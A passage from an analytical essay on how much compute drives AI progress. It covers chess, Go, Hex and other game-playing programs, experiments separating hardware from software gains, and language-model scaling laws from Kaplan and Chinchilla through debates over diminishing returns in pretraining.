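The network thus learned from search, and some of the compute that earlier programs had used during play went into training instead. AlphaGo Zero's training compute is estimated at around 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games. The finished programs needed much less compute to play. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four such chips and was far stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

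Search during play still mattered a great deal. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero was more than 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than when it played the move its network rated highest. AlphaZero learned chess by the same procedure and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, but did much more calculation on each one.

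### How closely strength follows compute

Thompson and colleagues measured the relation between compute and playing strength across the whole record. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Up to 2006 they used results against human players, and after that they used games between programs at the World Computer Chess Championship. For Go they worked out ratings from the rank of each human opponent and the number of extra stones. They then fitted a straight line:

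Elo rating = *a* + *b* × log10(compute)

Here *b* is the number of points that go with a tenfold increase in compute.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of compute | Positions examined per second | FLOP per second |
| Data points | 31 | 104 |
| Growth in compute per year | 38% | 95% |
| Elo points per tenfold increase | 242 | 246 |
| Variation in strength associated with compute | 88% | 49% |
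| Elo points per tenfold increase, comparing changes only | 93 | 209 |

A gain of 242 points for ten times the compute is about 73 points per doubling, and is close to the rule of 200 points per tenfold increase that Deep Blue's designers used in their planning. Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, where steady improvement also took exponentially growing compute. This supports the first premise of the argument for a limit. Returns in chess, measured in rating points, showed no sign of having collapsed.

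The 88% measures how closely ratings and compute moved together, not how much of the improvement compute caused. Thompson and colleagues attribute only the remaining 12% to other factors, such as better algorithms that do not depend on compute. But software improved over the same years, so their calculation can count programmers' improvements as the effect of compute.

A hypothetical case shows how large the error could be. Suppose ten times the compute adds 120 points, and better software adds 17 points a year. At 38% annual growth, compute takes about seven years to grow tenfold, and in that time software adds about 122 points. A line fitted to ratings and compute alone would show a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, matching the published figure, although about half the gain came from software. The line could also fit the data very closely, because both contributions grew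 steadily.

Thompson and colleagues checked for this danger by testing whether unusually large increases in compute went with unusually large increases in rating, as shown in the last row of the table. In Go, most of the effect remained, at 209 points. In chess, it fell to 93 points, with a margin of error stretching from no effect to about 200 points. They point out that this is a demanding test, since programmers may need time to make use of new hardware. Still, the chess record cannot establish the 242-point figure as the effect of compute alone.

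Thompson and colleagues' main defence is that engineers in these fields have tested what more compute does, and that organisations spent heavily on larger machines because those tests showed a benefit. This is a good reason to believe that compute helped, but it does not establish how much. They also accept that the argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when people began to spend less on the machines.

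The measures of compute are also imperfect. For chess, positions per second depends partly on programming. Regan describes a way of storing the board as 64-bit numbers that lets a program update a rook's possible moves in two machine cycles. This method increases positions per second on the same chip, and the increase is counted as more compute in the regression. For Go, FLOP per second leaves out training time, which accounted for a large part of AlphaGo Zero's compute. Since the two games use different measures, the near match between 242 and 246 is probably a coincidence.

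It is also unclear whether gains from software written for faster machines should count as software or hardware progress. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson says that users in weather forecasting must keep redesigning their algorithms to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more computing power. The redesigned algorithms would achieve little on an old computer, and the old algorithms might achieve little on a new one. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* suggests separating the effects by measuring how much less compute a new program needs to beat an old one running on the old machine, and how much more compute an old program needs to match a new one running on the new machine. If the second ratio is much larger than the first, much of the apparent progress in software was adaptation to better hardware.

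### Rating lists and Grace's estimate

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has long rated chess programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that progress on the association's list was very regular from 1984 to 2018. The largest exception was in 2008, when the top rating rose at once by about four years' worth of normal progress.

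Even that jump has two causes. Grace found that the association had just moved to computers with processors twice as fast and four times as many cores, and that the average program gained about 120 points as a result. At the same time, a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists showed a jump without changing their hardware, so the new program must account for part of it.

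Grace estimated that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that faster hardware was responsible for about half of this. The evidence for Go also suggested about half. Grace describes the chess estimates as very noisy. They draw on informal sources such as forum discussions, where the usual figure was 60 points for doubling the processor's speed. But half is easier to defend than 88% as an estimate of compute's contribution, because Grace tried to subtract the effect of hardware from the total. Versions of one program, Rybka, differed by about 200 points on equal hardware, which shows that software progress was substantial.

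### What each game supports

Chess supports the case for more compute better than Go does. From 1973 to 1997, programmers kept the same basic design, full-width search with a handmade scoring formula, and their programs kept getting stronger as machines improved, past the point where Berliner expected progress to stop. Better software contributed throughout, perhaps as much as hardware did, but beating the world champion did not require a wholly different method.

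In Go, that design would have gained little from AlphaGo's hardware. Even with ideal pruning, 7,500 times the compute would have let it search only about three half-moves further, and it would still have had no good way to score the positions it reached. Critics were right that Go needed a new method, but the methods that worked were general ones for search and learning, as Sutton would expect. AlphaGo Zero succeeded without learning from human games.

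The new method would not have been enough on the computers of 1997 either. The fastest supercomputer that year performed about 10^12 operations a second, so AlphaGo Zero's 10^23 FLOP of training would have taken about 3,000 years. A version fifty times as efficient would still have needed more than 60 years.

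## Experiments that change the hardware or the software of game programs

Chess hardware and chess software improved over the same years, so the historical record alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed. Experiments can separate their effects by changing one while keeping the other fixed.

### One program at different depths

In 1982 Ken Thompson ran matches between copies of Belle, the chess machine that was then world computer champion. The two copies were identical except that one searched a half-move deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that depths ranged from three to eight half-moves, and that each extra half-move added 246 Elo points on average, with no sign of shrinking gains. A larger experiment in 1983 extended the depth to nine half-moves. The average gain was 217 points, and the gains seemed to shrink at ratings above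 about 2000. Thompson still guessed that 12 or 13 half-moves would be enough to compete for the world title, which is about the depth Deep Blue reached in 1997.

Each of Thompson's matches lasted only 20 games. A score of 75% over 20 games is compatible with a true expected score anywhere from 56% to 94%, or a rating lead of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz found that all seven such experiments published between 1982 and 1997 used too few games, and said a match needs at least about 1,000. Hans Berliner based his forecast that depth alone would not produce a world champion on the HiTech experiment, which had 16 games per match.

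Heinz then ran 17,150 games between two copies of the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths from 5 to 12 half-moves. This time the diminishing returns were statistically significant. As both copies searched deeper, the copy that searched an extra half-move won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same.

### Slowing down a modern program

In a test published in 2020, Hippke, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, estimated how well a modern chess program would play on old computers. Hippke ran about 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8, released in 2016, played slower copies of itself and several older programs. Hippke used the results to rate Stockfish 8 at each amount of search, then used speed benchmarks to estimate which year's home computers could search that much. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have matched Garry Kasparov's rating of 2850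 on a 100 MHz PC from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him.

Hippke repeated the test in 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, by playing Stockfish 8 against a copy with half the time, then halving the time repeatedly. The numbers differed from the first test's, but the overall pattern was similar. Hippke had estimated that Stockfish 8 would still be rated about 3000 on a home computer from 1997, so with better software, such a machine could have done what IBM needed 480 special chips to do.

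Halving the time at the top of this ladder lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 14 points. That figure is probably too low. It came from 100 games, and even if nine in ten of them were draws, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way. In *Stockfish 8*, on the computer chess forum TalkChess, Kai Laskos estimated that doubling the same program's time adds about 90 points.

Larger tests also show diminishing returns, though the decline is less abrupt. Ed Schröder, a veteran chess programmer, played 35,750 games for *time odds matches* (2021). Doubling the thinking time added 54 to 88 points for Stockfish 11 and 15 to 38 for the stronger Stockfish 14, with smaller gains at longer times. For Fruit 2.1, which is roughly a thousand points weaker than Stockfish 14, each doubling added 112 to 124 points, with no clear decline.

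A similar experiment with Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, covers a much wider range. In each match, one copy examined twice as many positions per move as the other. These are five of the eleven results:

| Positions per move | Elo gain from doubling | Expected score of the faster copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 → 4,000 | 303 | 85% |
| 16,000 → 32,000 | 208 | 77% |
| 128,000 → 256,000 | 136 | 69% |
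| 512,000 → 1,024,000 | 115 | 66% |
| 2,048,000 → 4,096,000 | 79 | 61% |

The first tenfold increase in Houdini's compute added about 890 points and the last about 330. Each doubling added roughly 13% less than the one before. If that pattern continued, all further doublings together would add less than about 550 points. Shannon's count of move sequences could not show whether the total gain from deeper search has a limit. Houdini's results look more like the approach to a limit, although no finite number of tests can confirm this.

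### How draws and similar opponents distort ratings

An Elo difference depends only on the average score, and draws pull that score towards 50%. Suppose a program wins 14% of its games, loses 2% and draws the rest. It wins seven times as often as it loses, but it scores only 56%, which gives it a lead of 42 Elo points. With the same ratio of wins to losses and no draws, it would lead by 338 points.

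The choice of opening positions can considerably change the measured gap between two programs. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports that Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 72 Elo points from balanced openings and by 164 from openings that gave one side an advantage, with the same time limits. Similarly, the Stockfish project announced a gain of no more than 20 Elo points for version 17.1, although it won nearly twice as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor.

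Draws also reflect a real limit. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe of chess, a program that rarely makes mistakes will rarely lose, even to a perfect opponent. A TalkChess contributor wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) that the best programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, and this limit may be the reason.

Matches between versions of one program tend to err in the other direction, by exaggerating differences in strength. This is probably because both versions evaluate positions in much the same way, and the stronger one finds nearly everything its opponent finds, plus a little more. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) gives the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 as 631 points in the project's own tests but only 379 on a list that included many other programs. If Houdini's results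 were inflated by the same proportion, its last tenfold increase in compute added about 200 points instead of 330.

### Christiano's two tests

One way around these problems is to measure how much extra compute the weaker program needs to match the stronger one. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using this measure to answer the title's question and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. He wanted to predict what a huge increase in research effort would do for AI software. If past improvements help only on much larger computers, they would be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve on the computers they already have.

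In the first of Christiano's tests, the new program runs on the old computer, and its compute is reduced until it plays only as well as the old program. In the second, the old program runs on the new computer, and its compute is increased until it plays as well as the new program. Only the second test also measures the gains from adapting software to bigger computers.

Christiano suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old program. By one estimate from Hippke's later graphs, Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so by the first test, hardware had improved more than software.

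For the second test, Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s, on a modern server against Stockfish 13. Rebel lost 1,893 of 1,911 games and drew the other 18. This result gave Rebel a rating of 2689, about 941 points below Stockfish's 3630. Rebel had been rated 2415 on a 1994 computer, so about 200 times the compute had added only 274 points. Hippke concluded that compute explained 23% of the 1,215-point gap between the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one, and that software explained 77%.

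That split is less precise than it looks, partly because the ratings of 2415 and 3630 come from different lists. The gain of 274 points is also only 36 points per doubling, which is low for an old program. Schröder's weaker programs gained between 61 and 127 points per doubling, though they were playing against themselves.

The match also did not establish how much compute Rebel would need to equal Stockfish at full strength. But Hippke found that Stockfish 13 could match Rebel on modern hardware while examining 800 times fewer positions. The ratio was only 50 at the level of 1995, which suggests that much of the newer software's advantage appears only on faster machines. However, the two comparisons used different programs, so this is only rough evidence of adaptation.

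Comparing versions of Stockfish is cleaner. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in very fast games. When games are six times longer, it needs about 16 times as long. The second figure is apparently an extrapolation, because the published matches stop at eight times, where Stockfish 17 was still ahead. A narrower search would produce this pattern, because a lower effective branching factor saves more compute the deeper a program searches. Stockfish 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49, although its effective branching factor is only about 13% higher.

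But not every comparison shows adaptation. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, and Stockfish 13 still matched Stockfish 3 when its compute was cut by a factor of about 30, though the second figure comes from only ten games.

### Training compute in Hex

These chess experiments vary the compute a program uses while playing. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) also varied the compute used for training. Jones used AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

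Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size. Jones used sizes from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training, matched them against each other, and found the best rating achieved with each amount of training compute. Between random play and perfect play, the results followed a simple formula:

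Elo rating = 510 × log10(*C*) − 430 × *n* − 4,400

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *n* is the width of the board, and a rating of 0 means perfect play. Ten times the compute adds 510 points. Widening the board by one costs 430 points, which takes about seven times the compute to recover, because 10^(430/510) is about 7. For perfect play on a 9 × 9 board, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. Formulas fitted to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, so in this game a researcher could forecast an expensive experiment from cheap ones.

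Jones then varied the amount of search during play on the 9 × 9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in inference compute, until the program hardly searched. With ten times the training compute, a program that had examined 60 positions per move could play equally well by examining about four.

With this trade-off, extra training reduces total compute only if the program plays enough games, because training happens once but every move requires inference compute. Training with ten times as much compute adds nine times the original amount and saves 14/15 of the compute for play. Total compute therefore falls only if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times as much compute for all its games as it used for training. Developers of reasoning language models face a similar choice.

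### Other games, and where the pattern fails

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with AlphaZero on other games. They pointed out that a constant Elo gain each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor means that playing strength follows a power law in compute. If a player's odds of winning are proportional to its strength, and strength grows as *C*^*α*, where *C* is compute, then ten times the compute adds 400*α* Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute has an expected score of 1/(1 + 2^(−*α*)).

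| Game | Most moves available | Exponent *α* | Elo gain from ten times the training compute | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (up to 9 × 9) | 81 | about 1.3 | 510 | 71% |
| Connect Four | 7 | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 288 | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | 6 | 0.37 | 148 | 56% |

Connect Four and Pentago have the same exponent, although Pentago offers up to 41 times as many moves. The number of available moves determines how much computation an exhaustive search takes, but evidently not how quickly a learning program improves with more training. Neumann and Gros could not explain why the exponent for Hex was so much higher. The cause may be the game itself or Jones's practice of making networks deeper as well as wider.

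In Connect Four and Pentago, the gains continued until the programs were close to perfect play. In Oware, a traditional African game of moving and capturing seeds, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports the same reversal in checkers. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the original networks had not reached the limit of the game.

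Neumann and Gros attribute the failure to how Oware and checkers end. Players remove pieces until the board is nearly empty, so many different games lead to the same few endings, which appear very often in the training data. Large Oware networks learned to judge these endings accurately but, late in training, became worse at judging openings. The loss mattered more than the gain because even a short search can handle a nearly empty board, while openings need good judgement.

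The explanation is less certain for checkers, where the effect on the training data is harder to see. In Oware, deleting the late positions does not fix the problem. In a separate toy game with the same symptom, Neumann and Gros fixed it by letting a new network generate training games only after it had beaten the current one. Larger networks can therefore stop improving play well before a program masters a game, but a small change in method may restart progress.

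### Why the experiments give software more credit

In the regression by Neil Thompson and colleagues, compute was associated with 88% of the variation in chess strength. In Hippke's experiment with Rebel, compute accounted for only 23% of the improvement. The figures differ partly because the regression's estimate for compute can include the effect of better software when both improve together. Hippke avoided this by running Rebel on a faster machine and changing nothing else.

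The order of the changes matters too. Hippke upgraded the hardware first and credited software with the rest. Nobody measured Stockfish 13 on the 1994 computer, but suppose its rating there would have been 3000:

| | 1994 computer | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 13 | 3000 (assumed) | 3630 |

Hardware accounts for 274 of the 1,215 points (23%) when the hardware upgrade comes first, and 630 points (52%) when it comes after the software upgrade. Both figures are correct. They differ because some of the improvement appears only when the new program runs on the new computer, and giving a single percentage means assigning that part to either the hardware or the software.

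Software's share of the credit also depends on the period. It grows over a longer interval because old programs gain less from each further doubling. Hippke attributed about half of the improvement to software over 10 years and more than three-quarters over 25. The regression goes back to 1957, when machines were so slow that each doubling probably made a much larger difference.

The experiments can also overstate software's contribution, because new programs contain the results of earlier computation. Since version 12, Stockfish has judged positions with a neural network, which its developers trained on modern computers. In tests on identical hardware reported in *Useful data*, version 12 improved on its predecessor by 174 to 217 points, depending on the openings, the largest gain between versions 7 and 15. In the experiment with Rebel, all the benefit of that training counts as software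 progress. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took more compute to produce than the old program's developers had available, but Hippke's match with Stockfish 13 did not exclude it.

### How far the results apply outside games

AlphaZero can generate as many practice games as its developers can pay for, and the rules determine exactly who won each one. In medicine or business, a system can't try a decision millions of times, and people may disagree about which result was better. More compute will help less in such fields if good data or reliable feedback is scarce.

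Chess programs also cannot improve beyond perfect play, and the best may be near it, so diminishing returns in chess are weak evidence about problems with far more room for improvement. Jones cautioned that the smooth progress in Hex might be specific to that game and its simple rules.

Chess may also be unusual in how slowly and steadily it has progressed. A commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that researchers study chess because it has decades of consistent measurements, and that choosing a field for this reason favours those with slow, steady progress. In other fields, a single discovery has sometimes made an impossible calculation easy. Christiano replied that chess is still useful as one case among several, because similar returns on research effort across many fields would be some evidence about neural networks.

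The measurements may not transfer either. Scaling laws for language models usually predict *loss*, a measure of error on text the model has not seen. Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four networks in a similar way, by comparing their predictions of the winner with a perfect player's judgements. As the networks grew, the prediction error first fell and then rose, even though the larger networks won more games.

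## Experiments on training larger language models

Developers can test whether larger language models predict text better much as Jones tested Hex programs, by keeping the method fixed, changing the scale and measuring the result. These experiments are the most direct evidence about brute force in training. However, they measure errors in predicting text, and a model that predicts text slightly better may be much more useful or hardly more useful.

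### How to measure a scaling law

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* was 1/2, the loss is about 0.69, and if *p* was 1/100, it is about 4.6. Researchers average this loss over text the model was not trained on. An average loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among *e*^2, or 7.4, equally likely tokens.

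To find a scaling law, researchers:

1. Train many models with different numbers of parameters on different amounts of text.
2. Measure the loss of each one on the same unseen text.
3. Find the lowest loss that any model reached with each amount of compute.
4. Fit a curve to these results.
5. Extend the curve to a larger amount of compute and, if they can afford it, train a large model to check the prediction.

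Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with transformers of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages. They fitted three formulas:

*L* = (*N*c/*N*)^0.076

*L* = (*D*c/*D*)^0.095

*L* = (*C*c/*C*)^0.050

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *C* is the training compute, split optimally between a larger model and more training. Each formula applies when the other quantities do not limit the model's performance. *N*c, *D*c and *C*c are fitted constants whose values depend on details such as how the researchers split text into tokens, and have no deeper meaning.

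The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls:

| What increases | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | about 1 million times |

Multiplying the compute *C* by a factor *k* divides the loss by *k*^0.05. To halve the loss, *k*^0.05 must equal 2, so compute must grow by a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576.

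The formulas held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the design of the network had little effect on the loss. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few per cent. They saw no sign of the trend ending, but expected it to flatten before the loss reached zero, which would mean predicting every token with certainty.

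### Chinchilla and later corrections

Two years later, a DeepMind team trained over 400 models, most of them larger than Kaplan's. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined the effects of model size and data in one formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*E* is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from limited training. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants found by fitting.

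Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

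*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found that most of the disagreement between the two laws arose because Kaplan and colleagues used small models and did not count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. Those parameters make up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one.

Hoffmann's formula also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had made the published formula worse.

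| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| *α* | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| *β* | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter, at about Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The corrected formula matches how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, using 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that some of the model sizes in Hoffmann's data also differed by several per cent from those given by the standard calculation, but that the practical advice still held.

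The formula is less reliable for predicting the loss of much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the models in Hoffmann's data that were trained with less compute, then tested it on models with up to 50 times more. The formula predicted the larger models' losses poorly, although it matched them well when they were included in the fit. A scaling law is therefore better treated as a local description of past experiments than as a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point.

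### The Scaling Paradox

Developers saw these smooth curves as a reason to build larger models. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the same curves show how poorly the approach scales. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used roughly 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so each generation took about 70 times the compute of the last. Each was visibly better, but people in most fields would expect that from 70 times the resources, and would see needing such increases as a sign that something was going wrong.

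Ord said that brute-force methods characteristically need exponentially more resources to make steady gains, as when a program tries every possible solution. The growth in Kaplan's formula is slightly slower, because compute rises as a power of accuracy. But if accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the power is 20. Computer scientists seldom regard a problem as manageable when the compute it needs grows that fast. By the same formula, 70 times the compute cuts the loss by only about 19%.

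Ord also argued that algorithmic progress does not solve this problem. Even if better methods cut compute requirements by a factor of three each year, the compute needed for the next improvement still grows just as steeply, from a lower starting point. By the test suggested earlier, such gains improve an existing method rather than introduce a new one, though the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is an exception.

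The millionfold figure assumes that a better model could remove all of the loss. In Hoffmann's formula, only the part above *E* can shrink. Pearce and Song calculate that this part is proportional to *C*^−0.178, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute. That seems much less discouraging, but partly because only the reducible part of the loss is being halved. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is unavoidable. Halving the rest would reduce the total by only 4%, and no amount of compute could halve the total. Neither the millionfold nor the 50-fold figure is the true rate of return on compute, because neither measures what a model can do.

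Ord conceded that progress over time had been impressive even if progress per dollar had not, and that the financial benefits could grow much faster than the technical measures. He also accepted that companies could increase spending a great deal before costs exceeded the possible value of automating human work. He thought the inefficiency of current methods might even be a reason to expect a sudden advance. People learn from far less text than language models do, so a more efficient method must be possible, and whoever found one could run it in data centres built for the current ones.

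### Prediction error and usefulness

A small fall in loss can accompany a large improvement in ability, as it did with Chinchilla. The corrected formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.026 (1.3%) lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why small differences in loss add up. Lowering the average loss by Δ*L* multiplies the probability of a text of *n* tokens by *e*^(*n*Δ*L*), so a fall of 0.026 makes a 1,000-token text more than 100 billion times more probable.

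Small improvements can add up over a long task in a similar way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task in which a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The number of steps *H* that it can complete with success rate *s* is

*H* = ln *s*/ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore makes the task it can complete at that success rate ten times longer.

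Sinha and colleagues then tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers, and at every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the larger ones kept an accurate total for many more turns. The gains did not appear to shrink as models grew, although each family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law.

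The formula overestimated how well these models would perform. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, because models became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had this problem too, while models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that scale can matter more on long tasks than on short ones, but fixing this weakness took a change in method.

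A lower loss improves performance more reliably on some tasks than on others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models trained on the same mixture of data follow roughly one curve from loss to performance on each task, even if their designs differ. But the curves vary greatly between tasks, and on some tasks performance can get worse as the loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however, concluded that a formula can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute.

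Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that experiments could refute the claim that errors fall as a power of compute, but not the claim that new abilities will emerge as errors fall, because the second claim does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Defenders of scaling who answer Ord by pointing to future usefulness therefore need a prediction about particular tasks as well as a loss curve.

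### The pretraining disappointment of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 several news organisations, including The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters, reported that pretraining larger models was bringing smaller gains (stories listed in the muckrAIkers podcast episode *The End of Scaling?*). This could have meant that the loss no longer followed the scaling law, that it still did but the models were no more capable, or that they were more capable but not by enough to justify the cost.

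Much of the reporting relied on anonymous sources. The Information reported that employees who had tested OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, found that it improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. These stories did not include the models' losses or the amounts of compute used, so readers can't tell from them which of the three explanations was right. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters on the record that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the reports by writing "there is no wall".

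Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, took the lack of a released model far ahead of GPT-4 as a sign that making models larger had stopped working reliably. He was summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, who thought it too early to declare this kind of scaling dead. The lack of such a model is weak evidence that scaling had stopped working, because the released models were not larger. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and that the leading models of late 2024 were roughly a tenth the size of GPT-4. Companies may have avoided larger models because their internal results were poor, or because smaller models cost less to run.

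OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, describing it as its largest model so far. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 71% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 54% for its earlier model GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason step by step, scored 80%. OpenAI charged software developers 30 times as much for text sent to GPT-4.5 as for text sent to GPT-4o, and soon announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to them.

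These results best fit the third explanation, that the model improved but not enough to justify its price when a cheaper method did better. OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute or loss, so outsiders cannot precisely check the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that the improvement matched the scaling laws.

Laboratories have since disagreed about what pretraining can still deliver. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a project leader, credited better pretraining and better training afterwards, and said the improvement over the previous version was as large as any the team had seen. Vinyals has an interest in the product, and better pretraining need not mean more compute. That same month, Sutskever, who also runs an AI company, made the more cautious prediction about a hundredfold increase in scale.

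### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, formerly head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues in the 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between compute and performance has become uncertain. Hooker's examples include Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters but outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

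An earlier essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), gives evidence that these are not isolated cases. Hooker tracked two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Over time, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model with 13 billion or fewer. Hooker attributes this to better data and techniques such as training models to follow instructions, which add little to training compute.

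The difficulty with these comparisons is that the smaller models were newer, and parameters are not compute. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that developers deliberately exceed it to get a model that is cheap to run. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B had about 3.5 trillion. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, which gives

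- Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much compute. Training on more text explains much of how such a small model could compete, but not how it outperformed Falcon with a fifth of the compute, so Hooker is right that better data or methods made a real difference.

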